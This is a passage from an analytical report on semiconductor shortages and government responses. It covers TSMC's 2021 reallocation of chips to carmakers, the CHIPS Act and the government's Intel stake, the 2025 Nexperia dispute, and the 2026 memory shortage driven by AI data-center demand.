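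Many of TSMC's extra microcontrollers were also going to arrive late. If its 2020 output was spread evenly over the year, TSMC had to make about 90 percent more in the second half of 2021 than in the second half of 2020 to reach its target. Wei said chips took at least six months to get from production to a carmaker, so many of the extra ones made in late 2021 would have reached assembly plants in 2022.

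To find the capacity, TSMC moved some customers from mature nodes to newer ones, where it had more room, and asked others to wait. Wang said foundries running at 100 percent of capacity would try for 102 or 103 percent and use the difference for cars. That would have added little, so most of the increase probably came from other customers' share or from capacity that TSMC had already planned to add. TSMC also planned more 28-nanometer capacity in Nanjing, China, but production there would not begin until late 2022.

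Chips for cars rose from 3 percent of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2020 to 4 percent in the second quarter of 2021, compared with 42 percent for phones, so TSMC had to rearrange little of its business. It expected the shortage to ease greatly for its own customers from the third quarter. Carmakers kept closing plants that summer and autumn, partly because COVID had shut packaging plants in Malaysia, and TSMC's extra wafers could not replace that lost packaging capacity.

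### Did governments or customers persuade TSMC?

The dates suggest that customers acted before governments did. Liu said TSMC learned of the shortage in December, and Wei called car chips the top priority nine days before anyone reported the German letter. But Wang did not say when other governments first got in touch, so some may have done so earlier.

Governments may have had more influence on how far TSMC went to help carmakers. *Taiwan economy minister speaks to TSMC about auto chip shortage* (Kao and Lee, 2021) reports that on January 25 Taiwan's economics ministry said TSMC would prioritize car chips if it could increase capacity further. Using only added capacity would have taken nothing from other customers. Three days later, after Wang had met the foundries, TSMC was talking about reallocating existing capacity.

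American pressure in May is less likely to have changed production. TSMC announced its "unprecedented actions" the day after a meeting with the Commerce Department, but it could not have planned them that week. Most of the chips that came out in the first half of the year had been started in the winter or early spring. The meeting may have persuaded TSMC to publicize its plans.

TSMC also had its own reasons to help. Wei expected the car business to grow faster than the company as a whole, and TSMC was building a fab in Arizona with government incentives. But it also had to avoid offending its bigger customers, and Liu denied favoring one customer over another, according to TechSpot's *TSMC chairman claims some companies are sitting on chip stockpiles*. Customers probably got TSMC to move car chips forward. Pressure from governments, above all Taiwan's, then gave TSMC a good excuse when it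 asked everyone else to wait.

### Why Washington issued no allocation order

The US government never ordered chipmakers to allocate chips to carmakers or anyone else during the shortage. It may have lacked the will, the legal grounds, the knowledge or the reach to do so. Comparing carmakers with medical device makers helps tell these explanations apart.

Legal doubts mattered more for cars, because a phone company could have challenged the findings that the Defense Production Act requires for allocation. Medical devices fit the law much better, as President Trump's use of it for ventilators had shown, but device makers got no allocation order either.

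Commerce couldn't tell real orders from duplicates, which seriously hindered any general plan for cars. But a company that needed one chip for a breathing machine could have given officials the part number and the supplier's name, and they wouldn't have needed to survey the whole industry to help it.

The biggest problem in helping carmakers was that most of the fabs that mattered were abroad, beyond the US government's reach. Rated orders to American plants and design companies could have helped particular buyers, but they could not have ended a worldwide shortage of microcontrollers.

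The remaining explanation is that officials did not want to intervene. By April 2021, the White House had privately opposed special treatment for one industry, months before it had the data to judge whether such treatment would work. Officials also needed chipmakers' cooperation on new American fabs, and any order favoring one industry would have angered the others. The medical groups asked for much less and had a better legal case but still failed, which is the clearest sign that officials were reluctant to use compulsion at all.

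Officials were reluctant to direct chips to carmakers and had little power to do so, and the two reasons are difficult to separate because each made the other worse. They could have directed less than a tenth of the relevant output, and much of the electronics industry would have opposed them. Asking TSMC was far easier and offered access to far more chips. If the same fabs had been in Ohio, the choice would have been harder because an order might have restarted assembly lines, though officials would still have had to explain to appliance makers and hospitals why cars came first.

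## What did the CHIPS Act change, and would it help in an emergency?

The CHIPS Act pays companies to build fabs in the United States, where American law can reach them. Members of Congress began proposing such subsidies before the worst of the shortage. They introduced several bills in 2019 and 2020, then put parts of them into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. That act became law on January 1, 2021, but included no money for the subsidies.

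Concern about China was a large part of the original case for the CHIPS Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors, CHIPS for America, and Appropriations* (2022), China's government had spent an estimated $150 billion building its own chip industry, and some members of Congress feared that production and research would move there. Others worried that a trade dispute or a war could interrupt supplies from East Asia. These concerns existed before the pandemic, and its disruptions "exacerbated" them.

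The shortage gave members of Congress from car-making districts their own reason to want the law funded. In October 2021 about 40 House members from both parties asked their leaders to fund it, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Debbie Dingell (2021), a Michigan Democrat. They wrote about idle assembly lines, furloughs and car prices, and did not mention China. They especially wanted $2 billion for legacy chips, though they conceded that stronger supply chains "will not happen overnight." Three months later the U.S. Department of Commerce also argued for the funding, using the results of its questionnaire.

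The Senate approved $39 billion for factories in June 2021, by 68 votes to 32, but Biden did not sign the final law, which provided the same amount, until August 9, 2022. Another year of shortage seems to have made the bill more urgent without increasing the funding for factories.

### What companies get and what they promise

The $39 billion pays for grants, loans and loan guarantees. At least $2 billion of it has to support legacy chips. A single project can't receive more than $3 billion unless the president, or an official acting for him, certifies that national security and the domestic chip supply require it.

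Companies can also claim a tax credit, which began at 25 percent of a fab's capital cost. Congress raised it to 35 percent in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The credit gets less attention than the grants but is often worth more. For a $20 billion fab whose entire cost is eligible, the credit would be worth $7 billion. A grant covering 12.8 percent of the cost, the share Samsung was promised for its Texas projects, would be worth about $2.6 billion. At 4 percent, the most that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considered appropriate in 2025, the grant would be worth $800 million.

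Getting a grant takes a long time. Commerce signs a preliminary memorandum with a company, examines its plans, negotiates a contract, and then pays as the company completes agreed stages. Commerce opened applications in February 2023, signed the first memorandum that December and announced the first final award in September 2024. One applicant complained that the process had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected."

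The contracts cover more than construction. Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024), worth up to $7.865 billion, required the company to limit stock buybacks for five years and spend $35 billion on research in the United States by the end of 2028. If some of its projects earned more than a set amount, Intel had to share the excess with the government. Intel also made promises about apprenticeships, child care and water use. The Congressional Research Service suggests that fewer criteria could speed up awards but might weaken accountability.

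Every recipient must also agree not to expand chipmaking significantly in China or any other country of concern for ten years. The U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* exempts existing legacy fabs and new legacy capacity that mainly serves the local market. In Intel's contract, "mainly" means that at least 85 percent of the output, by value, goes into products used in that country. A recipient could therefore build a legacy fab in China to supply Chinese carmakers but not American ones. In a repeat of 2021, the restriction would rule out one source of extra microcontrollers. A company that breaks the agreement and doesn't remedy the breach can lose its whole award.

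### Did the government gain a claim on the chips?

In a shortage, the statute gives the government no right to buy a subsidized fab's chips, go ahead of other customers or tell the fab what to make. It directs Commerce to favor companies that will provide "a secure supply" for national security, manufacturing and critical infrastructure, but only when choosing whom to fund.

NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, published its call for applications, *CHIPS Incentives Program*, in 2023. Reviewers would consider whether an applicant could give the government access to its output. For older nodes, they would ask whether the fab could easily switch to other kinds of chips "in times of disruption." The agency also wanted projects that could keep running for a time without foreign plants or staff. A good answer could help a company win an award, but it would bind the company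 only if Commerce wrote it into the contract.

The published obligations in Intel's contract include no such duty, although the parties blacked out some passages. The closest clause would have required a buyer of Intel's processor design business to get at least 60 percent of its leading-edge chips from Intel's foundry. This would have kept the fabs busy, but it would not have reserved any chips for an emergency. Other companies negotiated their own contracts, and some may have promised more.

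The main exception is Secure Enclave, a program that the CHIPS Act funds and the Defense Department oversees. It pays Intel about $3 billion to expand trusted production of leading-edge chips for the US government, according to Intel (2024). That production could matter a great deal to the military in an emergency, but the program is not meant to supply carmakers or hospitals.

The law did little to help the government find out who was buying chips. Applicants had to tell Commerce which customers, "or categories of customers," they planned to supply, so they could avoid naming buyers. Chipmakers had done the same in 2021, when they reported sales to the car industry instead. The statute lets Commerce request records from recipients, and it mentions reviewing their status and their compliance with the China limits, but not tracking orders in a shortage.

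The CHIPS Act did help the government indirectly, because every new fab in the US adds capacity that officials can direct with rated orders. But the power to issue those orders still depends on Congress renewing the Defense Production Act.

### What the money had built by 2026

By the end of January 2025, Commerce had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion, plus $5.5 billion in loans, for 40 projects. TSMC, Intel, Micron and Samsung received about 84 percent of the combined total. TSMC's package was the largest, at nearly $11.6 billion including loans.

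Several of the biggest projects have fallen behind their original schedules, as the Congressional Research Service's account from July 2026 makes clear:

| Project | First planned start | Revised start | Reasons companies or others gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Phoenix fab | 2024 | 2025 | Too few workers who could install the equipment |
| TSMC, second Phoenix fab | 2026 | 2027 | Uncertainty about the award, among other things; AI demand later brought the date forward from 2028 |
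| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2025, as announced in 2023 | Reportedly, slow federal funding |
| Micron, first fab in Clay, New York | 2028 | Late 2030 | Longer construction times, labor and supply shortages |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Business needs and market demand |
| Amkor packaging plant, Peoria, Arizona | 2027 | 2028 | A change of site and a larger project |

A fab's opening date is a poor guide to how many chips the country could count on. A fab that has opened may still be installing equipment, and its existing customers may have booked everything it can make. The Congressional Research Service lists the companies' awards and schedules but not how many wafers each fab starts, which officials would need to know before placing large rated orders.

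Most of the money also went to different chips from those whose shortage had stopped car production. About 59 percent of the award funding was for leading-edge logic chips and 20 percent for leading-edge memory. Only 10 percent, or roughly $3 billion, was for current-generation and legacy chips combined, and it was spread over many kinds of products.

Another 12 companies had preliminary agreements but no final award by June 2026. They included Microchip, which makes microcontrollers, and Analog Devices, which makes analog chips. The 12 agreements totaled less than $1.6 billion, about a fifth of Intel's original award. Some of the companies may have become less eager to expand once the shortage turned into a surplus. Meanwhile, TSMC reportedly planned to make fewer legacy chips to meet demand for leading-edge ones, and other large chipmakers were making similar changes.

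Packaging, which chips need before anyone can use them, remains a weak point. Intel's award covered advanced packaging in New Mexico, so some of this work can happen in the United States. But Amkor's Arizona plant isn't due to start until 2028, so many chips from new American fabs probably still have to be packaged in Asia, where rated orders don't apply.

### The government becomes an Intel shareholder

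In March 2025 President Trump told Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act and argued that tariffs would do more to bring fabs to the United States. His administration then set out to renegotiate the awards instead. By July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no awards that Commerce had publicly canceled or reduced. Micron received another $275 million after it promised to invest more.

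Intel's deal changed the most. In August 2025, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), Commerce agreed to release $5.7 billion of the company's grant early and to pay about $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave as that work proceeded. In return, Intel would issue up to 433.3 million shares at an average price of about $20.50. On completion, the government would own 9.9 percent of the company and be its largest shareholder.

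The shares give the government few powers. Commerce must vote with Intel's board on directors and most other proposals, though it can vote freely on matters that would breach the deal or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. It could not sell shares for the first year, and after that it can sell them only through broadly marketed offerings. It can also buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51 percent within five years. Intel's chief financial officer said the deal was meant to discourage the company from selling that business.

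None of these terms lets Commerce choose Intel's customers. Suppose officials wanted Intel to use a tenth of its wafer starts to make chips for companies repairing the power grid. Shareholders don't vote on production schedules, and the government would normally have to vote with the board. A request from the government, as the largest shareholder, might persuade Intel's managers. If it didn't, officials would need a rated order, which they could have issued without owning any shares.

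Commerce also gave up much of its control over what Intel builds. An amendment in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27 removed the construction milestones, profit sharing and regular reporting. It deleted the entire annex of program requirements, including its blacked-out passages, but kept the limits on expansion in China.

Under the amendment, a project now counts as complete once Intel has spent at least the amount of the original award on eligible costs across all its projects. Intel certified that it had already done so, so it could apparently abandon the Ohio fab without having to return the money. Intel said in July 2025 that it might cancel the fab if it couldn't find more customers, but it was still building there in June 2026.

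Supporters of the deal hope that Intel will become a national champion in advanced chipmaking. Critics expect favoritism and political interference. Intel warned investors that courts or Congress could declare the deal invalid, and that its foreign business, which brought in 76 percent of its 2024 revenue, might suffer. The government gave up a detailed construction contract for an investment that could make or lose money. For emergency supply, it would have been useful to keep the contract's milestones and reporting requirements, though keeping Intel's fabs under American ownership may still prove valuable.

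### Has it increased long-run capacity?

The best argument for the subsidies is that fabs cost more in the US. *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), by ITIF, a think tank that favors the credit, estimates that building and running a US fab for ten years costs at least 30 percent more than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. It attributes as much as 40 to 70 percent of the difference to government incentives.

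Suppose a fab would cost $20 billion over ten years in Taiwan and $26 billion in the United States. If $15 billion of the American cost were for construction and equipment, the 35 percent tax credit would be worth $5.25 billion and close most of the gap. Without the credit, a company would need another reason to build in the United States, such as customers who insist on American-made chips or the threat of tariffs.

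It is harder to tell how many fabs companies would have built without the subsidies. GlobalFoundries committed to a second fab in New York in July 2021, and Samsung announced its Taylor fab that November, both before Congress had funded the subsidies, so critics can reasonably ask why taxpayers should pay for them. But the companies may have made these plans because they expected the money. GlobalFoundries was reportedly waiting for the law to pass before it submitted construction plans. A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed its bill.

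TSMC credited AI demand, not the subsidy, for bringing forward its second Phoenix fab, while Intel delayed its Ohio fab for lack of demand despite being promised $1.5 billion for it. A grant lowers the cost of a fab but doesn't create demand for its chips. Still, the subsidies probably moved some leading-edge production to the United States and made it easier for TSMC to expand there when orders surged, though they have done much less for legacy chips.

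The gains may also be hard to sustain. The Semiconductor Industry Association projected that 67,000 of the US chip jobs created by 2030 could go unfilled. The law's yearly funding for factories ended with fiscal 2026. Under the rules in force in July 2026, the tax credit covers only fabs whose construction begins before December 31, 2026. If building in America still costs 30 percent more after that, the next generation of fabs may need more subsidies.

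### Would it help in the first year?

Only fabs already running would matter much in an emergency that began tomorrow, because a new fab started on the first day wouldn't open within the year.

Suppose a subsidized fab starts 20,000 wafers a month, and on January 1 officials give priority to a chip it already makes. If delivery takes 26 weeks, the first extra chips arrive around July 1, and only wafers started by the end of June become finished chips by the end of the year. Even if officials took every wafer start, they would get 120,000 wafers' worth of chips in the first year, half of what the fab starts annually. The fab's existing customers would get only the chips already in production.

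If the chip was made at a foreign fab before the emergency, officials would probably get none in the first year, because moving the design to a US fab would take too long. They would have the same problem if the wafers were ready but the only suitable packaging plant was in the region where the emergency began.

The act would still leave the country better off than it was in 2021. A working fab in Arizona would give its American customers leading-edge chips that a port closure in Asia could not immediately cut off. Commerce may also have some informal influence over companies waiting for their next installment, since agreed completion dates run as late as October 2033. It gave up the influence that came with Intel's main award when it released the money early.

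How much the CHIPS Act would help in an emergency depends on which chips ran short. Its focus on leading-edge fabs makes more sense as insurance against losing Taiwan's chip supply than as a response to the shortage that helped get the law passed. A carmaker short of 90-nanometer microcontrollers could not get them from TSMC's new fabs in Phoenix. More capacity at a company like Microchip would help it more, but Microchip signed one of the program's first preliminary agreements in January 2024 and still had no final award two and a half years later.

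## How did governments act in the chip shortages of 2025 and 2026?

Carmakers ran short of cheap legacy parts again in autumn 2025, this time because of a dispute between governments over one company. A few months later they were competing with AI data centers for memory chips. In both cases officials could draw on the experience of 2021, and the European Union had a new law written for such an emergency.

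### How Nexperia's chips stopped moving

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips, and a single car can contain hundreds of them. It belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group. Nexperia has fabs in Germany and Britain, but about 70 percent of its shipments before the dispute came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

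On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order against Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act of 1952. The order let the government block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia, its future in Europe or its critical technology. It could last at most a year, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*. The minister acted after signs that the chief executive had moved assets and intellectual property to a foreign entity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economic Affairs issued order against Nexperia over governance concerns*.

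Karremans was not trying to steer chips to anyone. He wanted to prevent Nexperia's products from becoming unavailable in an emergency, as the Government of the Netherlands explained in *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Within weeks they were unavailable anyway:

- **October 4:** China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese business and its subcontractors from exporting finished parts.
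- **October 7:** An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng.
- **October 12:** The Dutch government announced its order. Manufacturers soon feared shortages, Maakindustrie's *Government intervention at Nexperia leads to concerns over chip shortages* reported.
- **Late October:** Nexperia's headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the Chinese business had not met its payment terms. Honda halted its plant in Celaya, Mexico, and cut production in the United States and Canada.
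- **October 30:** Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The White House then said China would let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume trade.
- **November 19:** The Netherlands suspended its order.

The Dutch order bound the headquarters in Nijmegen but could not make the Dongguan plant ship anything. China could stop shipments of the finished chips but had no control over the European wafers. Each government therefore controlled only part of the production process that carmakers depended on.

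### Washington's part

The US government probably helped cause the dispute. In December 2024, the Commerce Department put Wingtech on its Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a license. On September 29, 2025, the day before the Dutch order, the department extended those restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, including Nexperia.

Court records showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to win an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure and called the timing a coincidence. Its worries about the chief executive may well have been enough reason to remove him, but the American warning gave it another reason.

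Washington also helped to end the export ban by suspending its own ownership rule for a year as part of the deal between Trump and Xi. IO+'s *Chips shortage averted* credits the deal with allowing exports to resume. The Dutch government then gave up its order in return for what China had already done, calling the move "a show of goodwill" in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). American officials did not use the DPA, which had no force in Dongguan either.

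Nexperia remained split after the deal. Its Chinese business sought other wafers and gradually rebuilt its own supply chain. In November 2026, Nexperia was seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, accusing them of setting up a rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). That month, the Amsterdam court put new limits on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia (Yicai Global, 2026, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*).

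Court-appointed officials are asking investors if they would buy a stake in Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials proposed separating the Chinese operations, but the officials deny planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). A carmaker that once bought a part from one company may end up choosing between two, each of which has had to replace something the other used to provide.

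### Why the EU left its crisis powers unused

The EU's Chips Act took effect in September 2023, and its crisis powers resemble parts of the DPA. If a severe shortage threatens critical sectors, the European Commission can ask member states to declare a crisis. Once they agree by a qualified majority, the Commission can require companies to answer questions about their capacity and supply problems. It can also buy chips for member states and issue priority-rated orders similar to those the US uses.

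The Commission did not start this process over Nexperia. It held talks with Beijing, the Dutch government and the companies instead.

Priority orders would have achieved little. They bind only plants that have a special status under the Act or whose owners accepted the duty in exchange for public money. The special status is for kinds of plant that Europe does not yet have, so Nexperia's old fabs were unlikely to qualify. Even a binding order could not have replaced the packaging plant in Dongguan, China. Suppose Nexperia normally ships 100 chips a week, 60 of them to carmakers, and 70 of the 100 are packaged in Dongguan. With that plant closed, 30 are left. If officials sent all 30 to carmakers, carmakers would get half their usual supply and other customers would get none. The real result would probably be worse, because the remaining plants don't package every type of chip.

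The law is also awkward to apply to car factories. Its list of critical sectors includes transport, health, energy and defense, but a railway or an ambulance service fits that list more easily than a car factory does. The DPA's phrase "national defense" is similarly awkward to apply to car factories.

Requiring companies to answer questions might have been more useful, because officials could have learned which suppliers of parts had weeks of stock, which had only days, and whether another company already made a substitute. But the member states would have had to vote first, and companies would have needed time to answer. China agreed to restart exports about four weeks after stopping them, whereas the Commerce Department's 2021 questionnaire took four months to produce published results.

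Diplomacy was also a reason to wait. The Commission would have been declaring a crisis while negotiating with Beijing, which could end it. Beijing had just retaliated against the Dutch government's use of emergency powers.

### How AI memory displaces ordinary memory

The memory shortage began with rising demand. DRAM is the working memory in phones, computers and cars. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM built for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. Manufacturers stack as many as a dozen DRAM chips on a base chip that manages the flow of data, and place the stack next to the processor (Deutscher, 2026, *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions*).

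HBM and ordinary DRAM therefore compete for the same wafers. HBM yields less memory per wafer because its chips take up more area per bit and one bad layer can ruin a stack. Micron, the only large American memory maker, told investors in 2024 that HBM needed about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory.

Suppose a company starts 100,000 DRAM wafers a month and moves 20,000 of them to HBM. Its output of ordinary DRAM falls by a fifth. At a three-to-one ratio, the 20,000 wafers yield as much memory as about 6,700 did before, so the company's total output falls by 13 percent. It may still earn more, because AI companies pay high prices for HBM.

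Three companies, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron, make more than 90 percent of the world's DRAM. All three have been moving wafers to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Data centers will take 50 to 70 percent of the memory made in 2026, according to estimates in *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the think tank CSIS. SK Hynix had reportedly sold its entire 2026 output of HBM and advanced DRAM by October 2025, according to EMSNow's *Will Trump’s new industrial policy make a tough global memory chip shortage*. Late that year, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers, Windows Central reported. A new memory fab costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to build, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

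Prices have determined who gets chips far more than they did in 2021. DRAM prices had roughly quadrupled in less than a year by August 2026, according to Akhter (2026) in *The True Cost of Cheap Chips*. The average price shoppers paid for a common 32-gigabyte memory kit rose even more, by 363 percent in a year, according to Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*.

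When prices ration chips, the cheapest products should disappear first, and they have. In June, the research firm Counterpoint forecast that smartphone shipments would fall 13.9 percent in 2026, the steepest drop on record, with cheap models hit hardest (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *Automakers, Retailers Warn US Memory-Chip Shortage Is Impacting Prices*, 2026). Carmakers can usually afford the higher prices, but they have more trouble if a supplier stops making a chip, because testing and approving a replacement for use in a car takes a long time.

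### What the buyers asked for

In a letter on April 14, 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio warned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Ohio car plants could stop as early as May. He recalled the idle assembly lines of the earlier shortage and asked Commerce to work with Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix so that American carmakers would be "fully supplied."

The headline of the press release from Senator Bernie Moreno's office, *Moreno Calls to Restrict Sale of Memory Chips Abroad* (2026), is about keeping chips at home until carmakers have enough, but the letter contains no request for export limits. Such limits could backfire, because many of the electronic parts in American cars come from factories in Mexico and Asia that need the memory chips to make those parts.

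Moreno identified a plant under US jurisdiction, unlike the Taiwanese fabs that mattered most in 2021. Micron's fab in Manassas, Virginia, makes legacy memory, the type most common in cars. A rated order to the plant would have bound Micron if an agency could show that the chips served the national defense. Because Micron is an American company, the government could probably also have required it to put rated customers first when selling chips from its Asian fabs.

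But the Manassas fab could not have supplied every buyer. CSIS says less than 2 percent of Micron's memory is made in the United States, though it may have confused this with the US share of the world's advanced memory, for which Commerce has given almost the same figure. By either measure, US fabs make very little of the memory that buyers are short of.

On June 3 nine trade groups wrote to Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The signers included the associations of carmakers and medical device makers, which had lobbied separately in 2021, and those of retailers and of cable and phone companies. NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026) blames the shortage on AI data centers. The groups wanted officials to ensure that memory capacity "adequately serves all segments of the market." They also wanted faster approval of redesigned products, more fabs in the United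 States and allied countries, and close tracking of supply and demand.

The groups did not mention rated orders or suggest how much memory each industry should get. Leaving these out probably helped the nine associations agree, since their members would be rivals under any allocation plan. The groups described price increases as already happening but wrote only of "risks" to the production of cars and medical devices. The carmakers' association would surely have told the government if many plants had closed by then.

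### What the chipmakers answered

SEMI, the trade association for chipmakers and their suppliers, replied to the pressure on July 1 in a letter to four cabinet secretaries. SEMI's *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026) opposed "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions" and argued that the industry was already responding. SEMI expected memory makers to spend $52 billion on equipment for their most modern type of fab in 2026, 29 percent more than in 2025, and total memory output to grow by 19 percent a year.

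Memory makers have good reason to fear price controls, because they lost heavily in the glut of 2023 and count on good years to pay for new fabs. But all three large producers belong to SEMI and are earning record profits from the shortage. Their argument is also weaker against allocation. If officials told Micron to sell some of its existing legacy memory to carmakers at the market price, Micron would lose little money and would still have as much reason to build new fabs.

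SEMI told the secretaries that memory makers were managing the shortage through long-term contracts and "structural allocations to critical end sectors", though it did not name the sectors or the amounts. It did not object to allocation itself. Long-term contracts help buyers who can commit to years of purchases but leave less memory for everyone else, and Burke and colleagues blame these contracts for much of the rise in consumer prices.

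The association asked mainly for tax relief. It wanted Congress to extend the credit for chip plants beyond 2026 and widen it to cover chip design and suppliers of materials. It also suggested tax credits for people who buy electronics. Credits for buyers would not ease the shortage. If a laptop maker can get memory for only 900,000 laptops, a $50 credit for each buyer won't let it build more, but it or its memory supplier could charge up to $50 more per laptop.

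In their letters, the trade groups and SEMI both asked for faster regulatory approval of products redesigned to use different memory. SEMI specifically mentioned medical devices and the Food and Drug Administration. Officials could have granted this request fairly quickly, and a device maker could then switch from a scarce chip to a more plentiful one without taking anything from another industry.

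### Lutnick's pressure on Samsung and SK Hynix

Lutnick pressed the memory makers, but mostly to build in the United States. In January 2026, at the groundbreaking for Micron's fab in New York, he said that memory companies could either build in America or pay a 100 percent tariff. In July he called on Samsung to expand its US memory production, according to *US government wants Samsung to make more memory chips in the country* (Farooqui, 2026).

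Raimondo had pressed TSMC for chips from its existing fabs, whereas Samsung agreed in July 2026 to build a new fab, which would not ease the shortage for carmakers or phone companies for years. If Lutnick also asked Samsung to favor carmakers, as Moreno wanted, he did so in private.

A tariff on memory would have raised costs further for American buyers during the shortage. In May, a coalition of industry groups warned the administration in CTA's *Coalition Letter on Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs* (2026) that broad chip tariffs would raise costs for manufacturers and data centers.

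Democrats accused Lutnick of making the shortage worse. In a July 22 letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), Representative Ro Khanna cited reports that Samsung and SK Hynix had not received all the CHIPS Act money Washington had promised them. He asked Lutnick whether Commerce was delaying it or seeking shares in the companies.

The payment delays don't explain the shortage, even if the reports of them are right. Samsung's $4.74 billion award was for logic chips in Texas, so paying it sooner would not have produced any memory. SK Hynix's $458 million award was for a plant in Indiana that will supply HBM for AI, and CSIS expects no relief from the company's new plants until at least late 2027. Khanna's case is stronger if the delays have made South Korean companies reluctant to plan memory fabs in the United States, because that would affect supply in the 2030s.

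### The quarrel over Chinese memory

China offered the only large new source of memory. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) makes flash memory, which stores data long term. The Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies. It removed them from the list without explanation in February 2026 and soon put them back.

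According to *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (Constantin, 2026), Apple asked the administration in June for approval to buy CXMT chips for devices sold in China. It also sought an assurance that Commerce would not put CXMT on the Entity List. ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* argues for allowing this. If Apple uses Chinese memory for its Chinese customers, it needs less from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which leaves more for other buyers.

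This works only if CXMT has chips to spare or can expand. Suppose CXMT makes 100 units of memory and sells them all to Chinese phone companies. If Apple outbids those companies for 20 units, they will try to buy 20 from Samsung instead, and the world will have no more memory than before. If Apple's orders help CXMT add 20 units of capacity, prices should fall a little everywhere. But Apple's money would then have helped a company on the Pentagon's list grow, which is what opponents in Congress fear.

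Those opponents came from both parties. On July 16 Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, urged Lutnick to speed up a review of CXMT for the Entity List. They also wanted a ban on Chinese memory in AI systems, data centers, federal computers and critical infrastructure, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026). They argued that subsidized Chinese chips would ruin Western memory makers. Later that month Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Schumer asked Apple to promise to keep Chinese memory out of its products. Micron, which had the most to lose from a cheaper competitor, lobbied on the same side.

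"The Trump administration is not in favor of that," Lutnick said of Apple's plan on August 14, and he confirmed that he had told the company so. But he had no rule to back this up, according to The Next Web's *The US told Apple not to buy Chinese memory chips*. An American company needs a license to share design information with CXMT or YMTC, but not to buy their standard chips, and Apple's chief operating officer said that the company's memory involves little customization. HP and Acer were already selling computers with CXMT memory outside the United States.

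The dispute went on through the autumn. CXMT sued the Pentagon to get off its list, according to *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* (Wang, 2026). In November Senator Tom Cotton called for a US ban on the company (Seyfferth, 2026, *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*). A week later, Williams (2026) said in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that American companies were still weighing their need for memory against the longer-term risks of buying it from China.

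Lutnick opposed Chinese supply even though prices had quadrupled and one of the country's largest companies was asking for help. The Biden administration had taken the same position on Intel's Chengdu plan, and opposition to Chinese supply is one of the most consistent parts of the American record.

### What Washington had done by December 2026

By early December 2026, the administration had announced no rated orders, allocation plan or compulsory survey for memory chips. Its visible actions were Lutnick's demands for new fabs, his warning to Apple, and continued support for Micron's American projects. The DPA was in force from spring through autumn, so officials had the authority to try such measures.

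| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for help | Carmakers, appliance makers and medical device makers, mostly separately | Carmakers, device makers, retailers and telecom companies in one letter; Apple on its own |
| Whose orders were in the way | Phone and computer makers' | AI data centers' |
| Who resisted | Chipmakers and electronics companies | Memory makers, through SEMI |
| What officials asked of foreign chipmakers | More car chips, customer data and US fabs | US fabs |
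| Use of the DPA | A threat to compel answers | None announced |

Lutnick made less public effort than Raimondo had to find out who was short of which chips, even though the trade groups had asked him to track the market. The administration may have thought it knew enough, since three companies make nearly all of the memory and everyone agrees on why it is scarce. It may also have seen less of an emergency, because companies that could pay the high prices were still getting chips.

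The comparison makes Washington's limited reach a less convincing excuse for inaction. Washington could not command TSMC, but it had legal power over Micron, and a great deal of influence because Micron was seeking its support. It still did not publicly direct any of Micron's output to carmakers. However, officials never faced millions of unbuilt cars, and they might have acted differently if Ohio's plants had closed in May.

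AI companies now get chips ahead of other buyers, as phone makers did in 2021, but few of the people asking for relief are willing to say that AI companies should get less. Moreno's letter doesn't mention AI. The nine trade groups blamed data centers and then praised AI's promise. Most fabs are already running at full capacity, so "adequately" serving every other industry in the near term means selling less to data centers.

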